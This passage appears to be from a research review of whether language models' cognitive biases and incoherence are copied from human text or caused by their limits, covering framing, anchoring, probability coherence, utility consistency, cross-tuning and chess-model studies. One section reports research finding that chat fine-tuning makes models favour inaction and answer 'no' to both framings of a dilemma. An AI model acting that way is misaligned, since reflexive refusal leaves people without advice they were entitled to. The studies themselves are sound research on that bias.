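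Five scenarios per bias is a small sample, and the agreement among the seven models does not make up for it. They all answered the same five framing scenarios, so a quirk in those scenarios would shift all their answers the same way. The larger benchmark from which Kraishan took the scenarios had found shifts in the same direction as people's. Kraishan also limits the conclusion to about 3,400 tokens of thinking, and some current models use several times that.

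Dropping the sign from the score also makes random error look like a shift. Even a model that ignored the irrelevant feature would show a small difference between versions, because an average of ten answers contains some random error, and without the sign every such difference is positive. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of one option on an 11-option scale, this alone produces an apparent shift of about 0.036. The difference between thinking and non-thinking models is smaller than that, at 0.031, so thinking may have only made the answers more varied.

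One simple change seemed to help. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios. The reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Still, the result suggests that how a model uses its extra tokens may matter more than how many it has. A model that sees only the altered version of a scenario has no control version to compare it with, and nothing in the prompt marks the number as misleading, so it can think for a long time without examining the source of its error.

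### Asking again in different words

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also uses more computation, and it can show how much of the model's incoherence random variation could explain. It cannot distinguish incoherence copied from human text from incoherence caused by the model's own limits, because either source can produce both noise and persistent incoherence.

Potash measured this in seven current models using the *law of total probability*:

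P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

In one of Potash's questions, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The model sees their track records. The probability that the plant closes must equal the probability that one newspaper is careful, times the probability of closure in that case, plus the corresponding product for the case where it is careless. With the correct figures, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

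He called the gap between the direct answer and the combined one the *residual*:

r = logit P̂(X) − logit D.

Here P̂(X) is the model's direct answer, D is the sum calculated from its other answers, and logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. If a model got every part of the plant question right but gave a direct answer of 0.40, the residual would be −0.405 − (−0.814) = 0.41.

For the questions that he asked in three wordings, Potash treated the residual for question i in wording k as r_ik = μ_i + e_ik, where μ_i is the part that stays the same across wordings and e_ik is noise with variance σ². The average of three wordings still contains noise with variance σ²/3. The estimate of persistent incoherence subtracts it:

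persistent residual = √[average of (r̄_i²) − σ²/3].

If the result under the root is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose one model's residuals on a question are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and another's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both have σ² = 0.09. The first model's result is 0 − 0.03, so its persistent residual is zero. The second's is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, so its persistent residual is 0.47. Three residuals are far too few for a reliable estimate, so Potash averaged over 83 sets of answers.

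| Model | Average size of residual, one wording | Noise (σ) | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Average residual with sign | Thinking tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 | 7,200 |
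| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The persistent residual gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average size of the residual. This happened with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was almost exactly consistent on most questions and far off on a few.

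GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally incoherent when asked once. The formula also predicts how their incoherence would differ if they were asked in more wordings, assuming those wordings behave like the first three.

| Number of wordings averaged | GLM 5.3, typical residual | Gemini 3.8 Flash, typical residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.28 |

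Thirty times the computation would remove almost three-quarters of GLM's typical residual but only half of Gemini's. But the 95% intervals for the two models' persistent residuals overlap, so a larger test could find a smaller difference.

Persistent incoherence could still come from copying or from limits. If the models had all copied one mistake from largely the same human text, their residuals should lean the same way. Many of Potash's questions asked about compound claims, which are made up of several smaller claims. People tend to overrate these, and copying that mistake would put the direct answer above the combined one. The residuals of Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro leaned this way, but Gemini's leaned the other way. Gemini's lean was strongest, at −0.32, on compound claims where the prompt described the evidence only in words such as "usually". Potash takes this as a sign that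 the errors come from each model's own training and not from a shared heuristic.

The leans were also small. Most persistent incoherence consisted of residuals that were positive on some questions and negative on others. A shortage of computation can produce this pattern too. Suppose a model judges every probability as the Bayesian Sampler does, by shrinking it towards one half, and let λ = N/(N + 2β) be the weight it gives to the evidence. If z has two possible states, the direct answer exceeds the combined one by

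λ(1 − λ)[P(X) − x̄],

where x̄ is the plain average of the two conditional probabilities. In the plant example, x̄ is 0.244 and P(X) is 0.307. With N = 2 and β = 1, λ is 0.5 and the gap is +0.016. If the newspaper were careful with probability 0.742 instead of 0.258, P(X) would be 0.181 and the gap would be −0.016. The same limited judge therefore errs in both directions and has no overall lean. Its gap goes to zero as N grows.

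Residuals were larger on harder questions, as we would expect if the models were short of computation. When a question from the simpler sets gave every number and needed only a calculation, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. On combined claims with evidence described in words, the averages reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. In every model, larger residuals also went with larger errors against the correct probabilities, partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

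Yet longer thinking was not associated with better coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and used the fewest thinking tokens. Other differences between the companies' models could explain that, so Potash also compared answers within each model. Across questions, the correlation between thinking tokens and the size of the residual ranged from −0.22 to +0.25, but a hard question can increase both. He therefore compared the three wordings of the same question and found correlations between −0.08 and +0.13, none of which differed reliably from zero.

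Potash observed how the amount of thinking varied from one wording to another but did not set it here, and the wording that drew more thinking may have differed in other ways. A direct test would run the same model on the same questions at several effort settings. Hägele and colleagues did this for error-incoherence and found small reductions at most.

Opus 5.5 was about three times as coherent as Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, but used fewer than half as many thinking tokens. This suggests that some other resource matters more than thinking tokens.

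### Larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that models' preferences become more consistent with scale. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. The researchers generally asked ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

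They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, which varies randomly around an average. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The researchers estimated the utilities from some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest.

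More capable models made more predictable choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples had circular preferences, compared with 25% if choices were random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

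This is what we would expect if the incoherence came from the models' own limits, but copying human text would also explain much of it. As models get better at predicting human text, they go from answering such questions almost at random to reproducing the preferences people express, which are mostly not circular. The results would distinguish the two causes only if models became more consistent than people answering the same questions.

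Circular preferences can also become rarer without the underlying ranking improving. Suppose three outcomes are evenly spaced in utility. If a model chooses the better of two neighbors 60% of the time, the formula implies that it chooses the best over the worst 69% of the time, and separate answers to the three pairwise questions are circular in 22% of cases. If the noise falls so that the model chooses the better neighbor 90% of the time, only 1.4% of cases are circular, though the ranking is the same. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models were more decisive.

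The researchers also found that larger models' utilities resembled each other more closely, and they suspect this comes from pretraining on overlapping text. If so, a model can copy its preferences from people and still be highly consistent.

The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later. Larger models' choices fitted *hyperbolic discounting* better, as people's choices tend to. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. For example, someone who divides a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay in months, prefers $100 now to $150 next month, because the later sum is worth only $75 to them. But they prefer $150 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, since those are worth $10.71 and $7.69. After a year, they will change their mind and choose the $100. Exponential discounting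 never produces this reversal, and it fitted larger models' choices less well.

We would expect this if larger models copied human inconsistency more exactly. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers fitted a curve and left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Hyperbolic discounting can also be reasonable for someone who is unsure whether a delayed payment will arrive.

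Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured scale by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rather than by number of parameters. A weak model that struggles with the multiple-choice format may score badly on MMLU and also answer "A" or "B" haphazardly when asked for its preferences, which would make those preferences look incoherent.

Their models also came from different developers and generations, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Newer models differ from older ones in their training text and fine-tuning as well as their size, and even two sizes from the same release may have had different fine-tuning. Comparing released models therefore changes the data along with the computation, so either could explain a difference in the results. The same problem affects the correlation that Richardson and colleagues found between training compute and human-like fallacies.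 A cleaner test would train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same fine-tuning.

Models sometimes choose the same letter whichever order the outcomes appear in. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because GPT-4o consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They therefore average the two orders and count such cases as a 50–50 preference, which makes the utilities fit much better. Averaging is a sensible way to find a model's underlying preferences, but a choice that depends on the order of the options is also an inconsistency, and averaging removes it before the test for consistency begins.

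Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives from some countries far more than others, with one Japanese life worth about ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this result depended on forcing the model to choose, by having GPT-4o compare lives from the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favored some countries. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

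This is compatible with the finding about circular preferences, because a model that values all lives equally has no circular preferences. But it reveals an inconsistency that the test for circular preferences misses, since a truly indifferent model should show no stable ranking without the neutral option. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o to say that lives are equal while a weaker preference remained, but the experiment does not test this.

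Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choices therefore often make a model look more decided than it is.

Newer models are also consistent within Mazeika and colleagues' format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated their procedure on seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices overall, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The models also passed checks for circular preferences. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, scored 93.6%, close to the 95.6% of Qwen3.6-Plus. Once models are reasonably capable,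 this measure may have little room left to show an effect of size. In the study's behavioral experiments, however, what the models did diverged from their fitted utilities.

A model that chooses consistently between pairs may still be inconsistent when its answers take another form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that read a description of someone's preferences and then estimated them in numbers. No single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce a model's average answers. Because the test used averages, noise alone would not explain the failure.

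### Predictions and results

| What the experimenter increases | Prediction if the incoherence is copied | Prediction if the model's limits cause it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on each question | It stays in the human direction, unless the model works out that the choices are equivalent | It shrinks, if the extra thinking addresses the error | Kraishan found no reliable reduction. Anchoring ran in the human direction and framing against it. Potash found no link between thinking length and coherence |
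| Number of answers averaged | Disagreement between writers averages out, and errors that most writers share remain | Sampling noise averages out, and errors from a fixed limit remain | GLM 5.3's incoherence was mostly noise. Four of Potash's seven models had detectable persistent incoherence, with no common direction |
| Model size | It settles at the human level and matches the human pattern more closely | It falls towards zero | Mazeika and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable models, but a better fit to human-like hyperbolic discounting. The models' training data also differed |

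## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change the text it learns from. If the model copied an inconsistency from its data, removing or reversing the inconsistency in the data should do the same in the model. If the inconsistency comes from the model's size or its computation per answer, it should appear whatever the training text contains.

This test can mislead. Dasgupta and colleagues' small network made errors because of its limited capacity, but those errors still depended on the mix of problems in its training data. A clean test therefore keeps the mix of problems the same and changes only the answers.

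### Swapping instruction data between two models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining, from the instruction data used in fine-tuning, or from chance differences between training runs. The study used OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, two models whose developers had published their training data and recipes. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and pairs each instruction with one answer.

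Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because the developers' fine-tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions. On a test of belief bias with valid arguments, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored +0.50. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean a shift in the human direction.

They then fine-tuned each model on both datasets, a procedure they call *cross-tuning*. They did this three times for each of the four combinations, which gave 12 models, and changed only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. The two models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases if biases come from the instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

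The test covered 32 cognitive biases, 30 of them from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues (2024) that has 1,000 test cases about management decisions for each bias. In an anchoring case, one version asks what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%.

Chance had a large effect on some biases. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data with different random seeds scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give negative information more weight. Averaging the three scores gave steadier results, and Itzhak and colleagues compared these averages with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models. Across the biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations, which the paper calls strong, account for only about a quarter and a third of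 the variation.

These four biases show how the comparison can turn out.

| Average score over three seeds | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias (past events seem predictable) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

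The framing effect, hindsight bias and belief bias depended on the pretrained model and changed little when the instruction data changed. Loss aversion depended on the instruction data. Most of the 32 biases showed less clear patterns.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, about 11% closer than models with different bases (1.33). Models that shared instruction data were about 4% closer than those that didn't (1.24 against 1.28), but this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers used a separate score for each of 6,000 scenarios, the differences were about 7% for the base and 3% for the instruction data, and both were statistically significant. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without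 information about their origins separated them by base, with two exceptions.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 or Mistral on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a dataset of chatbot conversations. These also grouped mainly by base model. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so a perfect split by base model would happen by chance one time in ten.

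The researchers conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data makes minor adjustments. Their data support the claim that pretraining has more influence than instruction data, but models with the same base still differed a great deal from one another.

### What a pretrained base includes

A bias that comes from pretraining may come from the model's size, architecture or training method rather than from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in all of these, as well as in the text they learned from. T5 processes its input in both directions, while OLMo processes it only forward. If T5's architecture caused its hindsight bias, the bias would survive a change of instruction data just as well as one copied from human text.

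The results therefore fit both copied incoherence and incoherence caused by the models' own limits. Llama 2 and Mistral have the same size and similar architectures, so differences in text are a more likely explanation in that comparison. But Meta and Mistral did not publish their pretraining text, so nobody outside the companies can check which differences matter.

The fine-tuning may also have been too light to show its full effect. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the improvement on MMLU that the developers' fine-tuning had achieved. The biases did not always carry over so well. Google's own fine-tuned T5 scored 0.44 on the framing effect, while the LoRA version that learned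 from the same kind of data averaged 0.11. (The Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning, which makes the light method less likely to explain the whole result.)

A more direct experiment would pretrain copies of one model, each on a different body of text, and then fine-tune them all on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues call this design "costly and unrealistic".

### How fine-tuning changes cognitive biases

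An earlier study by the same team seems to point the other way. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions and found that the cognitive biases mostly appeared after fine-tuning.

One of the biases was the *certainty effect*. Suppose someone chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. If u(x) is the value they place on $x, they prefer the $4,000 option in the first choice when 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), the condition for preferring it in the second. A coherent person therefore takes the $4,000 option both times or neither time, however much they dislike risk. Many people take the $4,000 option in the first choice but the certain $3,000 in the second.

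Another was the *decoy effect*. Someone prefers a cheap phone to a better, more expensive one, but switches to the better one when the shop adds a third phone that costs even more and is no better. No fixed ranking of the phones can produce both choices. The third was belief bias.

| Bias | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | T5 | Fine-tuned T5 | Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
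| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in every model family, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy effect was less consistent. The fine-tuned T5 scored −0.18 when the target was the more expensive product, because it almost always chose that product anyway, so a decoy could not increase the preference.

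An intermediate GPT-3.5 model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned only on instructions, scored 0.24 on the certainty effect. Davinci-003, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.67. Itzhak and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback strengthens biases further, but OpenAI did not disclose every difference between the two models.

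The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. The 2024 study tested whether biases get stronger with fine-tuning, and the 2025 study compared which models have similar patterns of bias after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could bring out tendencies that a model already had. A pretrained model that hardly follows the question cannot show a preference that depends on the question's wording. In the decoy test, for example, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were.

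Random answers can hide a bias that a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned a framing effect of 50 points but responds to the content of a question only 10% of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. The measured effect is 5 points. If fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to the content 90% of the time, the measured effect rises to 45 points, even though the instruction data contained no framing effect.

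Itzhak and colleagues partly tested this explanation by showing the pretrained models a few unrelated example questions in the right format. Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its fine-tuned version, which is consistent with the pretrained model already having the bias. The other pretrained models still showed little bias, so either fine-tuning added some or the examples were not enough to make them follow the questions.

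More computation had no consistent effect here. Among the fine-tuned T5 models, the 11-billion-parameter model had higher scores than the 3-billion-parameter one on three measures and lower scores on two. GPT-4 reasoned more accurately than earlier GPT models and had a weaker certainty effect than davinci-003 (0.20 against 0.43 when both saw one example first). But its decoy effect with a more expensive target was much stronger (0.38 against 0.00).

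### Inconsistencies that people do not share

Fine-tuning can also produce an inconsistency that people answering the same questions do not show. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied how models decide or advise on moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with someone on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model answers no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

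Two tendencies overlap in the research. *Omission bias* is a preference for doing nothing, and *yes–no bias* is a preference for the word "no". Suppose a model says yes 20% of the time when asked whether to act and 40% of the time when asked whether to do nothing. The 20-point difference reflects its preference for doing nothing, which could be coherent because a person can consistently prefer not to intervene. But the two figures should add up to 100%, and they add up to 60%. The missing 40 points come from the preference for "no" and make the answers incoherent.

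*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. People's answers depended only slightly on the wording and showed no bias toward yes or no. Two further studies, one with reworded dilemmas and one with everyday conflicts from an internet forum, gave similar results.

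In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 that differed in their fine-tuning: the pretrained model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

A comparison of only the pretrained and chat versions would leave open the possibility that the pretrained model lacked the bias because it did not follow the questions well. Centaur had learned to answer questions of this kind and still lacked the bias, so the bias probably came from something specific to chat training. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior had caused the biases.

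That origin fits neither category neatly. The model's size and computation did not cause the bias, because Centaur started from a model in the same family. But people do not contradict themselves in this way, so the model cannot have copied it from their answers to such dilemmas. Raters may reward caution, and because "no" usually sounds cautious, the model may have learned to say "no" even when the question makes it the riskier answer. Each rating could be sensible on its own. The reversed framing effect that Kraishan found in both thinking and non-thinking models may have a similar origin.

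Cheung and colleagues' results also limit what we can conclude from cross-tuning. Two collections of instructions barely changed the overall pattern of bias in OLMo and T5, but a commercial model's chat training can add a strong new bias. Chat training usually includes reinforcement learning, which the cross-tuning experiment left out.

### Changing the data in chess

Researchers have used smaller systems to run the experiment that Itzhak and colleagues call unrealistic. *The Moral Choice Machine* retrained one program, which represents sentences as lists of numbers, on different collections of text, and the program's moral associations changed with the source. But those associations are values and need not be inconsistent. Chess is a better test of copied mistakes, because chess engines, which play far better than any person, can measure how much each move reduces a player's chance of winning.

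Most chess programs for casual players are strong engines that developers have weakened by limiting how many moves ahead they look. If people made mistakes simply because they look too few moves ahead, such an engine should make the same mistakes. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this by trying to predict the moves of players on the website Lichess in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525.

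They compared three kinds of chess program. Stockfish was the strongest conventional engine, and they ran it with 15 limits on how far it could look ahead. Leela learned only from games against itself, and they used versions from different stages of its training. Maia was a set of networks with Leela's design, each trained on 12 million human games from one band of skill to predict the next move without looking ahead.

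| Program | Highest share of human moves predicted | Skill band where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, games of players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, games of players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
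| Maia, games of players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones at every depth. The version that looked furthest ahead was generally best at predicting even weak players, although it played far better than they did. Reducing Stockfish's computation made it play worse, but not more like a person. Each Maia network was best at predicting players near the skill level in its training data. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels in one model, and its largest improvement over the earlier networks was in predicting bad moves.

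This experiment changes the training data while keeping the network's design and size fixed. It shows that a network can learn to reproduce the errors of a particular group of people, and that reducing a machine's computation does not automatically produce human errors. The second finding weakens the idea that anything with too little computation will fail as people do. Human chess errors could still come from too little computation, though, because people and engines can be limited in different ways. Stockfish at depth 5 checks a large number of positions a few moves ahead, while a person may follow one promising line much further and never notice an alternative.

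McIlroy-Young and colleagues also let Maia look ahead by simulating ten possible continuations before each move. This lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, so the extra computation made Maia less like the people it had learned from. Simulating more than ten continuations made no further difference.

### Which errors a vote removes

A model that learns from weak players can play better than any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games one character at a time, without showing them the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish.

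At a temperature close to 0, the first two models both played at a level of about 1500, far above anyone in the first model's data. This should not happen at temperature 1, because a model that matches the players' move frequencies gets the average of their results, which cannot exceed the best player's result.

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, because the model chooses their most common move. In one invented position, 30% of players find the best move and the other 70% split evenly among 14 different mistakes, so the model plays the best move. In another, 40% find the best move but 45% fall for the same tempting capture, so the model plays the capture.

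| Position | Best move at temperature 1 | Best move at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Players make many different mistakes | 30% | 100% |
| Most mistaken players make the same mistake | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 35% | 50% |

Voting removes the scattered mistakes, so the model plays better overall, but it also makes the model fall for the capture every time because that mistake is shared. In the same way, a framing effect that most writers share becomes a complete reversal at temperature 0.

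Zhang and colleagues found that the gains did come from particular positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. It also raised how often the model trained on the weakest players chose the engine's top move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. Voting may also explain why most Maia networks best predicted the moves of players slightly stronger than those they were trained on, since Maia always picks the move to which it gives the highest probability.

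The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not varied enough. They measured how varied players' moves were in common positions and found less variety among stronger players. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, players rated 1500 would mostly make the same mistakes as each other, which voting cannot correct.

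The models' own limits might also explain the result. Two models reached about 1500, and the third failed to exceed it. A network of 50 million parameters that plays without seeing the board might not get much beyond that level whatever games it learns from, in which case the lack of variety in the data would matter little. All three models were the same size, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Training larger models on the same games would help, because the ceiling should rise if it is due to size but not if it is due to shared mistakes.

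Chess mistakes are errors by an outside standard, and players can make them without contradicting themselves. But like chess mistakes, copied incoherence can differ from writer to writer or be shared by many, and choosing the most common answer can strengthen the shared kind.

### Removing inconsistency from the text

If models get their biases from pretraining text, developers could try to clean it. Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracing a bias back to particular training examples and excluding them, or measuring biases during pretraining to catch them early. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to correct in the data than social biases. Developers can, for example, balance a dataset so that it does not associate a profession with one sex. But cognitive biases pervade language, and to correct them developers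 must decide what the right answer would be.

In the disease problem, always taking the certain option is coherent, and so is always taking the gamble. A developer who rewrites inconsistent passages must therefore either choose an attitude to risk for the model or preserve a range of attitudes and make sure that none of them depends on how the problem is worded.

Removing every inconsistent writer from the training data would not guarantee a consistent model. A group of consistent writers can still have inconsistent majority preferences (Condorcet's paradox), and models may learn fallacies from valid reasoning. To know what a model copied, an experimenter needs to know the text's inconsistencies in advance, which is easiest if the experimenter generates the text.

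### Three corpora and three model sizes

An experiment could use three corpora (collections of text) with the same topics, vocabulary and length. Each would contain many short passages in which someone chooses between a certain option and a risky one. Half the passages would describe the outcomes as gains and half as equivalent losses. The corpora would differ only in how often people choose the certain option.

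| Corpus | Certain option, gain wording | Certain option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Human direction | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Reversed | 40% | 60% | −20 |

The certain option is equally popular overall in all three corpora, so a model cannot produce different gaps just by learning that cautious choices are more common in one corpus. The experimenter would train models of three sizes on each corpus, with the same architecture and training procedure, and measure the gap on new choices.

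If models copy, the gaps should approach 0, +20 and −20 as the models grow. If the models' own limits cause the gap, it should be the same for all three corpora and shrink with size. Both causes may operate at once, and a simple formula can separate them:

G = w·g + l.

Here G is the model's gap, g is the gap in its corpus, w is the share of the corpus gap the model has learned, and l is the gap its own limits add. If G₊ is the model's gap after training on the human-direction corpus and G₋ is its gap after training on the reversed one, then w = (G₊ − G₋)/40 and l = (G₊ + G₋)/2. As a check, the model's gap after training on the consistent corpus should equal l.

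The next table assumes that w rises from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.95 as the models grow, while l falls from 12 points to 6 to 1. The last column shows a mixture of the two causes.

| Model size | Copying only (consistent, human, reversed) | Limits only (all three) | Both causes (consistent, human, reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0, +4, −4 | +12 | +12, +16, +8 |
| Medium | 0, +12, −12 | +6 | +6, +18, −6 |
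| Large | 0, +19, −19 | +1 | +1, +20, −18 |

The models trained on the human-direction corpus have similar gaps across sizes (16, 18 and 20 points in the last column), but the cause changes almost completely, from the small model's limits to the large model's accurate copying. Someone who tested only these models could miss that change and conclude that size hardly matters. Existing comparisons of language models of different sizes have a similar problem, because nearly all of those models learned from human text.

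The experimenter should measure the gaps at temperature 1, or read the model's probabilities directly, because at temperature 0 a 20-point gap would look like a 100-point gap.

The corpora would also need many examples, because small models might miss a pattern as weak as the 20-point gap. Learning the gap lowers a model's average loss by only 0.020 per answer compared with ignoring the wording, less than a sixth of the gain from learning the students' answers to the disease problem. The experimenter would have to train several copies of each model with different seeds, since changing only the seed moved some of the scores in Itzhak and colleagues' study by more than half of the scale's positive range. Three seeds for each of the nine combinations would mean 27 models.

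That is a lot of training for models with 7 or 11 billion parameters, but smaller models can be used to study the question. Zhang and colleagues' chess models had 50 million parameters, and Salvatore and colleagues trained models with up to about a billion on their lists of nouns. Small models trained on narrow text might behave differently from a commercial model, so the experiment would show how copying and limits change with model size in a controlled setting, but not how much each contributes to a particular product's mistakes.

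The hardest part of the experiment would be choosing the rest of the training text. A model has to learn that the gain and loss wordings describe the same outcome, which might take a large amount of ordinary writing. That writing contains people's framing effects, which would add the same gap to all three corpora and look like a limit of the model. Comparing models of different sizes would help to tell the two apart, because a gap copied from the shared text should stay or grow as the models get larger. Generating all the text with a program would avoid the problem, as long as the program doesn't introduce a framing effect of its own.

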